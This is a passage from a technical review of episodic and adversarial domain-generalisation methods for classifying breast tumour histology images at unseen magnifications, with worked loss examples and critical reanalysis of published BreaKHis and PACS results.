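L_ds = average of ℓ(wᵢ(φᵢ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all source domains i

The first is standard training. The second makes each single-domain pair competent in its own domain and leaves it ignorant of the others.

### Three losses with a frozen partner

The remaining losses combine parts that do not match. A bar marks a part whose weights stay constant while the program minimises that loss:

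L_F = average of ℓ(w̄ⱼ(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all pairs i ≠ j

L_C = average of ℓ(w(φ̄ⱼ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all pairs i ≠ j

L_R = average of ℓ(w̄ᵣ(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ) over all source domains i

To lower L_F, the shared extractor must turn an image from domain i into features that a classifier from domain j can use. To lower L_C, the shared classifier must cope with features from an extractor that has never trained on such images. In L_R, the partner is a classifier wᵣ with random weights, which has trained on nothing at all. The full objective is

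L_agg + L_ds + λ₁L_F + λ₂L_C + λ₃L_R

The best weights vary between datasets. For PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, Li, Zhang and colleagues set λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ to 2, 0.05 and 0.1. For VLCS, which combines four collections of object photographs, they used 7, 5 and 0.5. The weight of the classifier loss, λ₂, differs a hundredfold between the two, and a developer has to choose it without access to the target domain.

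A random classifier can help train the extractor because its weights stay fixed after initialisation. If it is a single linear layer, those weights define a fixed direction in feature space for each class, and L_R pulls the features of that class towards the same direction in every domain. L_agg has a similar effect, but it also adjusts the classifier's directions to fit the features.

L_R is also the only one of the three losses that works when the source domains have different classes, for example when one hospital labels eight tumour types and another labels tumours only as benign or malignant. Each domain then gets its own random classifier. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a network this way on datasets that included pedestrians, traffic signs and handwritten characters. They set the loss weight λ₃ to 2.5/(t + 50) at step t, which starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.0025 by step 950 of 100,000,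 so the loss mainly affected early training.

### Why the frozen part must not learn

Suppose a classifier trained at 200× computes a score s = a + 2b, where a measures how irregular the nuclei are and b measures coarse texture. The probability of malignancy is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For a malignant 40× image, the shared extractor outputs a = 2 and b = −1.5, so the score is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

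The extractor could lower this loss by producing a higher b for such images, which is the purpose of L_F. But the classifier could also lower it by changing its own weights. One gradient step of size 0.5 would change them from 1 and 2 to about 1.73 and 1.45, raising the probability to 0.78 and cutting the loss to 0.24 without the extractor learning anything. After many such steps, the 200× classifier would also learn to classify 40× images, removing the mismatch. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe this as data from one domain "polluting" a classifier that should stay naive.

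Freezing a part of the network fixes its weights but still lets the gradient pass through it. In L_F, the gradient passes through the frozen 200× classifier to the shared extractor, because updating the extractor requires calculating how its features affect the score. In L_C, the frozen extractor comes before the shared classifier, so the gradient doesn't need to reach it. The single-domain parts continue to learn from their own images through L_ds.

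### One training step with three magnifications

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested Epi-FCR on actions filmed from different angles and on objects in photographs and drawings, but not on images at different magnifications, so the following example is only an illustration. Its source domains are the 40×, 100× and 200× images of BreaKHis, and its target domain is the 400× images.

1. The program draws a batch of images from each source magnification and trains each single-domain pair on its own batch.
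2. It passes a benign 40× image through the shared extractor and the shared classifier, which gives the ordinary loss.
3. It passes the shared extractor's features for the same image to the 200× classifier. If that classifier predicts "malignant", the loss is high, and its gradient changes only the shared extractor.
4. It passes the image through the 200× extractor and then the shared classifier. This loss changes only the shared classifier.
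5. It passes the shared extractor's features to the random classifier. This loss again changes only the shared extractor.
6. It multiplies the losses by their weights and updates the shared extractor and classifier.

The same happens for the other images and partners. Three magnifications allow six mismatched combinations, since each magnification's images can go to the partners of the two others. Before these steps begin, the single-domain pairs train alone for a few iterations, so that their later mistakes come from an unfamiliar magnification rather than a general lack of training.

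To check that training had the intended effect, the researchers tested such combinations on PACS, for example by pairing paintings with a classifier trained only on cartoons. The cartoon classifier was more accurate with features from an Epi-FCR extractor than with features from an extractor trained in the standard way. This shows that the optimisation works, but it is weak evidence about accuracy on new domains, because Epi-FCR trains on such combinations directly.

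### A mismatched partner and a trial update

MLDG evaluates a trial update on a held-out domain, whereas Epi-FCR pairs mismatched parts of the network in their current state, without simulating an update. Epi-FCR also trains the shared feature extractor and classifier on every source domain at every step.

Epi-FCR can also differ more from standard training than MLDG, whose trial step is tiny, because λ₁ directly sets the weight of L_F. With λ₁ = 2, as on PACS, a mismatched prediction counts twice as much as an ordinary one in training the shared extractor.

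Neither type of mismatched pair in Epi-FCR fully simulates deployment. When the finished network receives a 400× image, neither its extractor nor its classifier has trained on that magnification. In the mismatched pairs, the shared part has always trained on the image's domain, and only its partner has not.

With BreaKHis, the 200× classifier would be trained on images of the same patients as the 40× images, though not on the 40× images themselves, so the shared extractor could lower L_F by passing on a patient's characteristic staining. Training each single-domain pair on a different set of patients would prevent this but leave each pair with fewer images.

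### Training time

Li, Zhang and colleagues timed 3,000 training iterations on PACS with ResNet-18. Standard training took 9.8 minutes. Epi-FCR took longer, about as long as MetaReg, but was faster than MLDG because it doesn't differentiate through a trial step.

Training with just L_F or just L_R was faster still, because only L_C requires a separate extractor for each domain. The extractor in ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while a final layer for seven classes has about 3,600. Without the separate extractors, the single-domain classifiers presumably have to train on features from the shared extractor, which would reduce the mismatch.

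Epi-FCR's speed advantage over MLDG depends on how MLDG is implemented. In the timing experiment from *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*, MLDG took about 4.5 times as long as standard training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) measured only 1.16 times for MLDG on a benchmark of everyday objects, and 1.45 times for its own method, RC-ALIGN. RC-ALIGN holds back one domain per episode, and its trial step includes a loss that pulls each image's features towards the average for its class in other domains. It uses the first-order shortcut, and the MLDG version in this comparison probably does too. Epi-FCR may not be faster than first-order MLDG, since it has to train several extractors.

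### More varied episodes from few source domains

In *Domain Generalization on Medical Imaging Classification using Episodic Training with Task Augmentation*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) argue that a network can overfit to the few exercises that MLDG can build from three source domains, just as it can overfit to a small set of images. The problem is common in medicine, where few hospitals have labelled images to share. In their method, ETTA-SE, "episodic" refers to trial steps like those of MLDG, not to pairing mismatched parts of a network.

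ETTA-SE still takes its trial step on all but one of the source domains, but its meta-test batch contains images from all of them, a change called mixed task sampling. In a batch of N images, domain k supplies rₖN, and the shares rₖ add up to 1. For example, if the trial step uses 40× and 200× images, a meta-test batch of 120 images might contain 72 at 100×, 30 at 40× and 18 at 200×. The next episode would use different shares.

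Li, Qi and colleagues tried several ranges for the held-out domain's share of the meta-test batch, using the task of telling epithelium (lining tissue) from stroma (supporting tissue) in microscope images. A share that varied between 0 and 1 worked best. With a share of zero, the batch contained only familiar domains, and the method did worse than ordinary episodes. The researchers also plotted the loss on the meta-test images and on the real target domain during training. Mixed sampling reduced the area between the two curves by about 14%, from 936 to 809, which they interpret as less overfitting to the training episodes.

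However, mixed sampling creates no new kind of image. Because the trial step does not depend on the shares and the meta-test loss is an average over images, random shares give the same average objective over many episodes as shares fixed at their means. Any advantage of varying the shares must come from the variation between steps. The experiment included fixed shares of 0 and 1 but none in between, so it does not separate the benefit of varying the shares from the benefit of a less extreme mixture.

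ETTA-SE also replaces the meta-test classification loss with two alignment losses. Both compare an image's features with prototypes, which are typical feature vectors for each class. The first loss is lower when the features point towards the prototype of their own class and away from the others. The second averages the features of each class within each meta-train domain and uses each domain's averages as a simple classifier. A 100× image thus gets one prediction from the 40× averages, one from the 200× averages and one from the shared classifier, and the loss increases with the disagreement between them. This resembles the mismatched classifiers of Epi-FCR but requires no additional networks.

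As in MASF, the trial step moves the weights by at most 0.0001, so the alignment losses and the mixed batches probably matter more than the trial step.

Episodes can also come from other tasks. *Meta Adaptive Task Sampling for Few-Domain Generalization* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) first trains a network with MLDG on related tasks that have more domains, then fine-tunes it on the new task. It chooses a task more often if its images have similar features to those of the new task, or if its features shift in a similar direction between domains. *MVDG* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2021) keeps the original domains but follows several training paths from the same weights. Each path goes through several random splits, and the method then moves the weights towards the average of the end points. This makes each update less dependent on a single split, but doesn't increase the number of possible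 splits.

### Dividing episodes by class as well as domain

*Exploring Dualistic Meta-Learning to Enhance Domain Generalization in Open Set Scenarios* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MEDIC++, which also uses trial steps but divides the images by class as well as domain. The method is designed for target domains that may contain unknown classes, such as a rare tumour. Besides the usual classifier, the network has a yes-or-no classifier for each known class, and it labels an image "unknown" if its confidence is too low. Each yes-or-no classifier trains on one class against all the others, so its boundary tends to lie close to the few positive examples. A known tumour at a new magnification can then fall outside the boundary, and the network wrongly labels it "unknown".

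The simplest version, MEDIC, uses two groups of classes and two groups of domains. Let F₁ and F₂ be the losses on benign and malignant images at 40×, and G₁ and G₂ the same losses at 200×. The trial step uses F₁ and G₂, and the program then measures F₂ and G₁ at the trial weights Θ̂:

F₁(Θ) + G₂(Θ) + β[F₂(Θ̂) + G₁(Θ̂)]

As with MLDG, a Taylor expansion reveals a reward for gradients that agree. Here it contains four dot products:

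F₁′·F₂′ + F₁′·G₁′ + G₂′·F₂′ + G₂′·G₁′

Each product compares two sets of images that share a magnification or a class, but not both. MLDG compares only whole domains.

With two classes, this division also discourages the network from classifying images by their magnification. In the trial step, every 40× image is benign and every 200× image is malignant, so the network could lower its loss just by recognising the magnification. The second half of the episode reverses this pairing, so the same shortcut is always wrong. An MLDG episode has no such reversal, because each domain normally contains both classes.

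MEDIC++ allows more groups and more steps. If the program spreads t groups of images evenly over n steps, the number of pairs of groups in different steps is

(t²/2)(1 − 1/n)

Nine groups give 36 pairs when split across nine steps, and still give 27 when split across three. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a few steps with several groups in each. They also found that the features of different classes became harder to tell apart when each step used a single group. They attribute this to batch normalisation, a common network layer that subtracts the average of the current batch. If all the images in a batch belong to one class, subtracting the average removes part of what distinguishes that class.

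The program can also choose the groups based on the network's mistakes. If the network often confuses lobular with ductal carcinoma, the program puts the two in different groups more often, so that training compares their gradients more frequently. Each episode ends as in Reptile, with a partial move towards the final weights.

Much the same team had proposed a different final move in *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Their method, Arith, takes one step per source domain and then moves towards the average of the weights saved after each step, because the last set of weights favours the most recent domain. With three domains, the first, second and third steps count for 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the move instead of equal shares.

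The 2025 paper also describes a problem with Adam, an optimiser that bases each step on a running average of gradients. At the usual setting, 90% of this average comes from previous steps, so a step on 40× images still largely follows gradients from the other magnifications. Arith therefore uses plain gradient descent within an episode and Adam only for the final update.

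## Trials of domain generalisation on unseen magnifications

Of the episodic methods described so far, MASF appears to be the only one tested on an unseen magnification. Two other groups tested different ideas on BreaKHis. One trained a network to remove information about magnification from its features, and the other pretrained a network on pairs of images of the same tissue at two magnifications. All three groups report higher average accuracy than their baselines at unseen magnifications, but only by about 0.4 to 2 percentage points.

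### MASF with one magnification held out

Sikaroudi and colleagues used AlexNet, an early and fairly small convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They first applied Reinhard normalisation, which shifts and stretches an image's colours to match the average and spread of those in a reference image. This evens out the staining but does not correct for differences in magnification. They then trained the network on three magnifications and tested it on the fourth, comparing MASF with standard training. The table gives the mean accuracy (%) over three runs and the spread between them.

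| Held out | Eight types, standard | Eight types, MASF | Gain | Malignancy, standard | Malignancy, MASF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 40.39 ± 0.46 | 44.37 ± 0.11 | 3.98 | 78.86 ± 0.23 | 81.01 ± 0.42 | 2.15 |
| 100× | 48.82 ± 0.39 | 50.82 ± 0.06 | 2.00 | 80.52 ± 0.34 | 80.98 ± 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 200× | 51.75 ± 0.26 | 52.82 ± 0.22 | 1.07 | 79.96 ± 0.86 | 80.99 ± 0.57 | 1.03 |
| 400× | 47.21 ± 0.19 | 48.27 ± 0.43 | 1.06 | 74.44 ± 0.31 | 77.25 ± 0.83 | 2.81 |
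| Average | 47.04 | 49.07 | 2.03 | 78.45 | 80.06 | 1.61 |

MASF did better in all eight comparisons, but these are not independent because both tasks use the same images. For malignancy, the gain at 100× is smaller than the spread across MASF's runs, and the gain at 200× is not much larger than the spread of either method. The gains at 40× and 400× are clearer. The spread covers only differences between training runs, so it does not measure how the result would change with other patients.

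A classifier that always answered "malignant" would be correct on about 68.6% of the images. On average, standard training is about 10 percentage points more accurate than that, and MASF about 11.

The results for tumour types look worse. Always answering "ductal carcinoma" would be right for 43.6% of BreaKHis images. With 40× held out, standard training scored below that baseline and MASF slightly above it. The 3.98-point difference between them is the largest gain in the study, but both scores are close to useless.

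A network can score this low without any change of magnification if it suits the task badly or has not trained well. In *Histo-MExNet*, Taufik, Arafath and colleagues (2026) trained several ordinary networks on the eight tumour types and tested each at its own training magnification. ResNet50 scored 47% to 53% and EfficientNetB0 45% to 49%, while DenseNet201 reached 74% to 82% on the same task.

### What the MASF experiment leaves open

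The accuracy of the same networks on new images at the three training magnifications is missing, so the drop in accuracy at the unseen magnification under standard training is unknown. MASF would have recovered about a third of a 5-point drop for malignancy, or about a tenth of a 15-point drop.

Sikaroudi and colleagues note that their malignancy scores are slightly below those of methods trained on every magnification. In one study they cite, Bayramoglu and colleagues' network averaged about 82% after training on all four magnifications. That is only 3.6 points above standard training in Sikaroudi and colleagues' experiment, which would leave little for any method to recover. But the two experiments used different networks and different test patients, so the comparison is very rough.

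The baseline may also be poorly tuned. The step sizes and most other settings came from experiments that Dou and colleagues ran on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the paper does not describe a separate search for settings that suit standard training on BreaKHis. The gains are one or two points, so a better step size for the baseline might remove them.

The paper also does not say whether the researchers kept all of a patient's images in the same split. They used 45% of the data for training, 45% for validation and 10% for testing. Overlap in patients between training and test data would help both methods, but it could help MASF more. Its triplet loss pulls together images of one class from different magnifications, and a network can partly achieve this by recognising a patient's stain or tissue.

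The size of the test set is also unclear. A tenth of the images at one magnification would be about 200, so a single image would change the score by half a point. If three runs differed at all, their scores would then vary by more than the reported ± 0.06. The researchers presumably tested on more of the held-out images than the stated split suggests.

As further evidence, they plot the test images' features in two dimensions, with 400× as the unseen magnification, and describe the benign and malignant images as well separated. But MASF misclassified nearly 23% of the images at 400×.

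The experiment does not test MASF's two extra losses separately from its episodes, so the gain, if it is real, may come from the losses rather than the episodes.

### How gradient reversal works

Ezuma and Medaiyese used gradient reversal to try to remove information about magnification from the features of ResNet-50, a much deeper network than AlexNet. They split the data by patient. Gradient reversal comes from domain adaptation but also works without target images.

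The network has the usual feature extractor φ and classifier w, plus a second classifier d that tries to tell from the features which magnification an image has. Training pursues two opposing aims:

minimise over φ and w, maximise over d: L_class(φ, w) − λL_mag(φ, d)

L_class is the ordinary classification loss, L_mag is the loss of the magnification classifier, and λ sets the weight of L_mag. Training adjusts the magnification classifier to minimise L_mag and the feature extractor to increase it. With three equally common source magnifications, a magnification classifier that assigns each one a probability of 1/3 has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. If even a good classifier cannot achieve a lower loss, the features contain no usable information about the magnification.

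A program could alternate between the two aims, but a gradient reversal layer between φ and d achieves them in one step. On the way forward, this layer passes the features on unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradient by −λ. The updates, with step size η, are then

d ← d − η ∂L_mag/∂d

w ← w − η ∂L_class/∂w

φ ← φ − η(∂L_class/∂φ − λ ∂L_mag/∂φ)

Suppose raising one weight in φ makes the network more sensitive to the size of nuclei in pixels. This helps the network recognise tumours, so the gradient of L_class for this weight is −0.2. It helps even more with recognising the magnification, so the gradient of L_mag is −0.5. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, and the update lowers the weight. With λ = 0.2, the combined gradient is −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the update raises it. A large λ can therefore remove features that are useful for diagnosis if they also reveal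 the magnification.

BreaKHis is a favourable case because the share of malignant images is almost the same at every magnification. The diagnosis therefore gives almost no information about magnification, so the network can in principle remove information about magnification from its features and keep information about the diagnosis. If one hospital has a much higher share of cancers than another, any feature that predicts cancer also helps to predict the hospital, so removing information about the hospital conflicts with keeping information about the diagnosis.

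Sikaroudi, who led the MASF experiment, later questioned more generally whether ignoring domain-specific information in favour of features common to all domains always helps. The question appears in *ALFA* (2023), which presents a method for unseen hospitals.

### Better ranking but more false alarms

Ezuma and Medaiyese held out each magnification in turn. In the table, specificity is the share of benign images that the network classified correctly. The averages are simple means of the four rows.

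| Held out | AUC, standard | AUC, gradient reversal | Accuracy, standard (%) | Accuracy, gradient reversal (%) | Specificity, standard (%) | Specificity, gradient reversal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40× | 0.950 | 0.963 | 86.7 | 85.6 | 65.4 | 58.9 |
| 100× | 0.981 | 0.986 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 96.2 | 86.5 |
| 200× | 0.962 | 0.989 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 66.7 | 79.4 |
| 400× | 0.936 | 0.934 | 89.0 | 88.0 | 81.4 | 68.6 |
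| Average | 0.957 | 0.968 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 77.4 | 73.4 |

Accuracy improved only at 200×, by 4.4 points, and fell by about one point at each of the other magnifications. Without the 200× row, average accuracy would fall from 90.2% to 89.3%, and the gain in AUC would shrink from 0.011 to about 0.005.

The published rates are precise enough to work out the underlying counts. They fit a test set of 1,394 images, of which 995 are malignant and 399 benign. The classifier labelled 1,253 images correctly after standard training and 1,259 with gradient reversal, six more. Gradient reversal increased the number of malignant images recognised by 21 and reduced the number of benign ones by 15.

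Ezuma and Medaiyese conclude that gradient reversal "consistently outperformed" both alternatives in calibration and in discrimination, which is the ranking of malignant images above benign ones, measured by AUC. However, its AUC was slightly lower than that of standard training at 400× and slightly lower than that of the third method, described below, at 40×. In their results section, they write more carefully that no method was best at every magnification.

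The evidence on calibration is stronger. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the images it gives an 80% probability of malignancy are malignant. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for malignant, 0 for benign). Always predicting the overall share of malignant images would score about 0.20. Standard training scored 0.089 and gradient reversal 0.063. These figures pool all four magnifications, so they don't show whether the score improved at each one.

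On average, gradient reversal ranked images somewhat better (higher AUC) but labelled more benign images malignant (lower specificity), which suggests that the decision threshold is part of the problem. A higher threshold would classify more benign images correctly but miss some cancers. But a developer who has no labelled images at the new magnification has to set the threshold using images at other magnifications, and the British mammography trial shows how badly a threshold can transfer to new conditions.

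The specificities are based on very few patients. BreaKHis has only 24 patients with benign tumours, so a test set with a fifth of the patients contains about five of them. Each supplies roughly 20 to 25 images at each magnification, and one unusual patient could shift specificity by 20 points or more. Averaging the four rows does not remove this problem if the same patients appear in all of them. The table also does not show how much the results vary when the patients are divided differently. Changing the division changed the accuracy of Ashab and colleagues' network by more than eight points.

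Patient separation makes this a better test than the MASF experiment. As with that experiment, though, readers can't calculate the drop in performance or the share recovered, because the test sets here contain only the held-out magnification.

### Do the features become more stable?

Ezuma and Medaiyese also looked for a small set of features sufficient for the diagnosis. They fitted a linear classifier to each network's features, with a penalty that sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They call the features with non-zero weights the signature. If a signature stays the same whichever magnification is held out, it may consist of features that do not depend on magnification.

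Signatures averaged 1,074 features with standard training and 306 with gradient reversal, while the AUC was almost the same (0.965 and 0.967).

| Held out | Signature size, standard | Signature size, gradient reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 40× | 90 | 36 |
| 100× | 2,048 | 512 |
| 200× | 117 | 505 |
| 400× | 2,042 | 172 |

ResNet-50 normally produces 2,048 features, so the penalty removed almost none of them in two of the four cases with standard training. Those two cases account for nearly all of the difference in average signature size. At 200×, the only magnification where gradient reversal clearly improved accuracy, the signature from gradient reversal was more than four times as large as the one from standard training.

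The researchers measured stability with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features shared by two signatures by the number found in either. With gradient reversal, the index was 0.99 between the signatures for 100× and 200×. The sizes of the signatures may explain this. If this network produced only 512 features, the 100× signature contained all of them and the 200× signature contained 505, so the overlap is 505/512, or 0.99, whatever the features represent. The same arithmetic gives 2,042/2,048, or almost 1, for standard training between 100× and 400×, and the paper does mention one isolated exception to the baseline's near-zero overlaps. High overlap between two nearly complete sets is poor evidence that a network has found features that hold at every magnification.

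These linear classifiers averaged 90.0% accuracy on features from standard training and 89.6% on features from gradient reversal. Replacing the final classifier therefore removed gradient reversal's small advantage in average accuracy, although the method was still about four points ahead at 200×.

### Adding artificial images

The third method in the experiment was standard training with extra images from a DCGAN, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains one network to generate images and another to distinguish them from real ones, and both improve by competing. The extra images were meant to prepare the classifier for a new magnification by making the training data more varied.

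With 40× images held out, the domain generalisation method did slightly better than standard training. AUC rose from 0.950 to 0.964, accuracy from 86.7% to 87.3% and specificity from 65.4% to 70.1%. With 400× images held out, AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.893, accuracy from 89.0% to 85.0% and specificity from 81.4% to 58.1%. The network classified 36 of the 86 benign images as malignant, compared with 16 after standard training. Accuracy also fell at 100×, from 95.0% to 89.7%, and slightly at 200×.

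Ezuma and Medaiyese's experiment supports the claim that GAN-generated images are no substitute for constraints on the features, but not their broader conclusion that this is true of varied data in general. A GAN learns to imitate its training images, so one trained on the source magnifications has no examples of the held-out magnification. It may also add artefacts that the classifier wrongly treats as signs of a tumour. Resizing real images to intermediate scales adds more relevant variety, and in *Mind the Gap* it improved accuracy between the standard magnifications.

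### Pretraining on pairs of magnifications

BreaKHis shows the same regions at four magnifications, which allows a network to learn from them without diagnostic labels. Chhipa, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Magnification Prior*, start from ImageNet weights and train the network to give similar features to two images of the same sample at different magnifications. The features of all other images in the batch should be less similar. For one pair with features z₁ and z₂, the loss is

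−log [exp(sim(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z₁, zₖ)/τ)]

Here sim measures similarity, and the sum runs over every image in the batch except the first. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss depends on images nearly as similar as the correct partner. Suppose the similarity is 0.9 to the partner and 0.8 and 0.7 to two other images. With τ = 0.1, the partner's share of the sum is about 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. With τ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the share is almost 1 and the loss is nearly zero. Training at that temperature therefore concentrates on images that are almost as similar as the partner, or more similar.

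The researchers compared three ways to choose pairs. The first always combines 200× with 400×. The second, "ordered pairs", picks one magnification at random and takes the other from a fixed list. The third, "random pairs", picks both at random.

After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned EfficientNet-B2, a convolutional network, to recognise malignancy at one magnification and tested it at the others. The table compares two pairing methods with ImageNet weights alone. Its figures are averages over all four training magnifications, and the drops are calculated on the assumption that the scores at familiar and unfamiliar magnifications come from the same networks.

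| Measure | Pretraining | Same magnification (%) | Other magnifications (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By image | ImageNet only | 91.24 | 82.79 | 8.45 |
| By image | Ordered pairs | 91.94 | 83.54 | 8.40 |
| By image | Random pairs | 92.23 | 83.88 | 8.35 |
| By patient | ImageNet only | 90.85 | 82.54 | 8.31 |
| By patient | Ordered pairs | 91.84 | 82.66 | 9.18 |
| By patient | Random pairs | 92.15 | 83.25 | 8.90 |

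Pretraining with random pairs raised image-level accuracy at other magnifications by 1.1 points, or 13% of the drop. But it also raised accuracy at the training magnification by 1.0 point, so the drop barely changed. The drop in patient-level accuracy grew. Pretraining seems to have produced a slightly better classifier overall, with little sign of the invariance to magnification that Chhipa and colleagues infer from these results. It helped more when labels were scarce. With labels for only 20% of the images, pretraining with ordered pairs raised accuracy at the training magnification from 86.5% to 88.9%.

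The supplement has a second table of cross-magnification results, but its image-level figures, including the spreads, are identical for training at 40× and at 100×. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the averages above come from the other table.

Pretraining in this experiment used unlabelled images at all four magnifications, including the target, so the test is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation. Exposure to the target magnification should help, so the small gain is surprising.

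A network can also match the pairs by colour, without learning how tissue changes with magnification, because two images of the same sample share its stain and its patient. The researchers varied the colours at random during pretraining, which makes this harder but does not rule it out. They divided the images into five parts with the same mix of classes, but did not say whether they kept each patient's images in a single part.

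### Gains from methods and differences between networks

A developer can also change the network itself. In *Histo-MExNet*, Taufik and colleagues combine several classifiers on top of a standard network, called the backbone, and add losses meant to keep the features biologically plausible. They trained this system on the eight tumour types at 100× with three different backbones and tested it at the other magnifications. The table compares accuracy in per cent.

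| Backbone | 100× (training) | 40× | 200× | 400× | Average of the other three | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 96.9 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 51.2 | 65.4 | 31.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 97.8 | 78.3 | 73.3 | 51.4 | 67.6 | 30.2 |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 92.1 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 65.1 | 27.0 |

The backbones differed by more than 10 points at 40× but by only 2.6 on average, and the best one at 40× was not the best at 400×. At 400×, all three scored less than 12 points above what always answering "ductal carcinoma" would score. With EfficientNetV2-S at 40×, the system's uncertainty estimates were nearly the same for right and wrong answers, so a user could not have told from them that the images were unfamiliar.

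*Histo-MExNet* says in its abstract that the system generalises better to unseen magnifications than single classifiers. The published tables do not test this, because they give the single classifiers' scores only at the magnifications used to train them. Taufik and colleagues also call joint training on all four magnifications, which reached 97.0%, the definitive answer to the problem. That test includes no unseen magnification, and because the images were divided at random, the same patients can appear in both training and testing. Bussola and colleagues found that such a division can add about 30 points to the score on the eight-type task.

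The next table sets the average gains from methods beside the average differences between networks, all at magnifications without labelled training images.

| Study | Comparison | Difference (points) | Patients kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sikaroudi and colleagues | MASF and standard training, eight types | 2.0 | Not stated |
| Sikaroudi and colleagues | MASF and standard training, malignancy | 1.6 | Not stated |
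| Ezuma and Medaiyese | Gradient reversal and standard training, malignancy | 0.4 | Yes |
| Chhipa and colleagues | Random pairs and ImageNet weights, malignancy | 1.1 | Not stated |
| Taufik and colleagues | Best and worst of three backbones, eight types | 2.6 | No |
| Jeevan and colleagues | Best and worst of eight networks, malignancy | More than 3 | Not stated |

On average, the choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of method, and for some pairs of magnifications it can matter far more. Among the networks Jeevan and colleagues tested, the best and worst were almost 22 points apart at 400× after training at 40×, and about 7 points apart after training at 100×. These gaps exaggerate the difference that a typical change of network would make, because they compare the best and worst of several networks.

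A comparison between papers suggests a larger effect from the choice of network. With standard training on three magnifications, AlexNet averaged 78.5% in the MASF experiment, and ResNet-50 averaged 89.8% in Ezuma and Medaiyese's experiment. This 11-point gap is about seven times MASF's gain for malignancy. The network may not explain all of it, because the experiments also differ in their test patients, colour processing and training settings. Patient overlap between training and test data is unlikely to explain the gap, since the higher-scoring experiment kept patients apart. It is unknown whether MASF would still improve a stronger network.

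No other group appears to have repeated the MASF experiment on magnification. Papers by Chhipa and colleagues and by Ezuma and Medaiyese cite it but do not include MASF in their comparisons. Sikaroudi's doctoral thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Gigapixel Image Representation*, devotes one chapter to magnification and most of the rest to unseen hospitals.

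## What the inventors of the methods reported

Between 2017 and 2021, the inventors of MLDG, Epi-FCR, MASF and ETTA-SE each reported that their method beat standard training, usually by 2 to 4 percentage points. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks are old and much stronger ones have largely solved the main benchmark. They are still worth examining because they made episodic methods popular, and because the score for standard training varied between papers by more than any of the methods improved on it.

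### PACS and its four styles

The main benchmark was PACS, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. The same four researchers later developed MLDG. PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Its four domains are styles of picture, and *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches.

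The PACS domains therefore differ in style, such as photograph versus line drawing, rather than in how the images were acquired. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately, because some earlier benchmarks compared photographs from different types of camera, and they argued that pretrained networks already coped with part of that difference. Success on PACS is thus only indirect evidence of how a method will handle a new microscope or magnification.

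To measure the shift, they compared a network trained on the target style with one trained on the other three styles. The second was 20.2 points less accurate on average. On VLCS, which contains only photographs, the gap was 10.0 points.

Photos are a special case because ImageNet pretraining has already fitted the networks to them. In the MLDG experiments, standard training reached 86.7% accuracy on photos but 53.1% on sketches.

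PACS is no longer difficult. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 98.6% for a linear classifier trained the standard way on features from CLIP ViT-L/14, a large network pretrained on captioned web images. CLIP probably saw many drawings and paintings like those in PACS during pretraining.

### Gains on PACS with AlexNet

All three teams ran leave-one-domain-out tests with AlexNet. MLDG raised average accuracy from 67.24% to 70.01%, Epi-FCR from 68.7% to 72.0% and MASF from 71.70% to 75.21%. The table shows the percentage-point gain over standard training in the same paper for each unseen style.

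| Method | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| Epi-FCR | 1.3 | 6.2 | −2.4 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| MASF | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

Sketches account for 44% to 62% of each average gain. If the 20.2-point gap is a fair estimate of the drop, MLDG recovered about 14% of it.

Epi-FCR scored 86.1% on photos, below the 88.5% from standard training. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this performance comparable, although the drop is larger than the method's gain on paintings. With ResNet-18 the drop was only half a point, from 94.4% to 93.9%. Training for robustness may have weakened some of the photo features learned from ImageNet, but the experiments do not test this.

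The same team also tested action recognition from five camera angles, which is closer to a change of imaging conditions. Averaged over 20 runs, standard training scored 90.6% and Epi-FCR 93.0%, while MLDG gave no benefit, at 90.2%.

### How much the episodes contribute

Li and colleagues tested the trial step of MLDG by setting its size to zero, which reduced accuracy from 70.01% to 67.93%. The trial step appears to account for about 2.1 of the 2.8 points gained. But they report no repeated runs on PACS, so it is unknown how much accuracy varies by chance.

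Their variant of MLDG, MLDG-GC, scored 68.43%, 1.2 points above standard training. It adds a reward that depends only on the angle between the gradients, and at the settings given for MLDG this reward can change the objective by at most 0.0005 in either direction. Unless such a small term has a surprisingly large effect, or the variant used other settings, scores in this experiment can differ by about a point for reasons unrelated to the method.

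Dou and colleagues tested the episodes in MASF separately from its two extra losses, which the magnification trial did not do. The averages over three runs were as follows.

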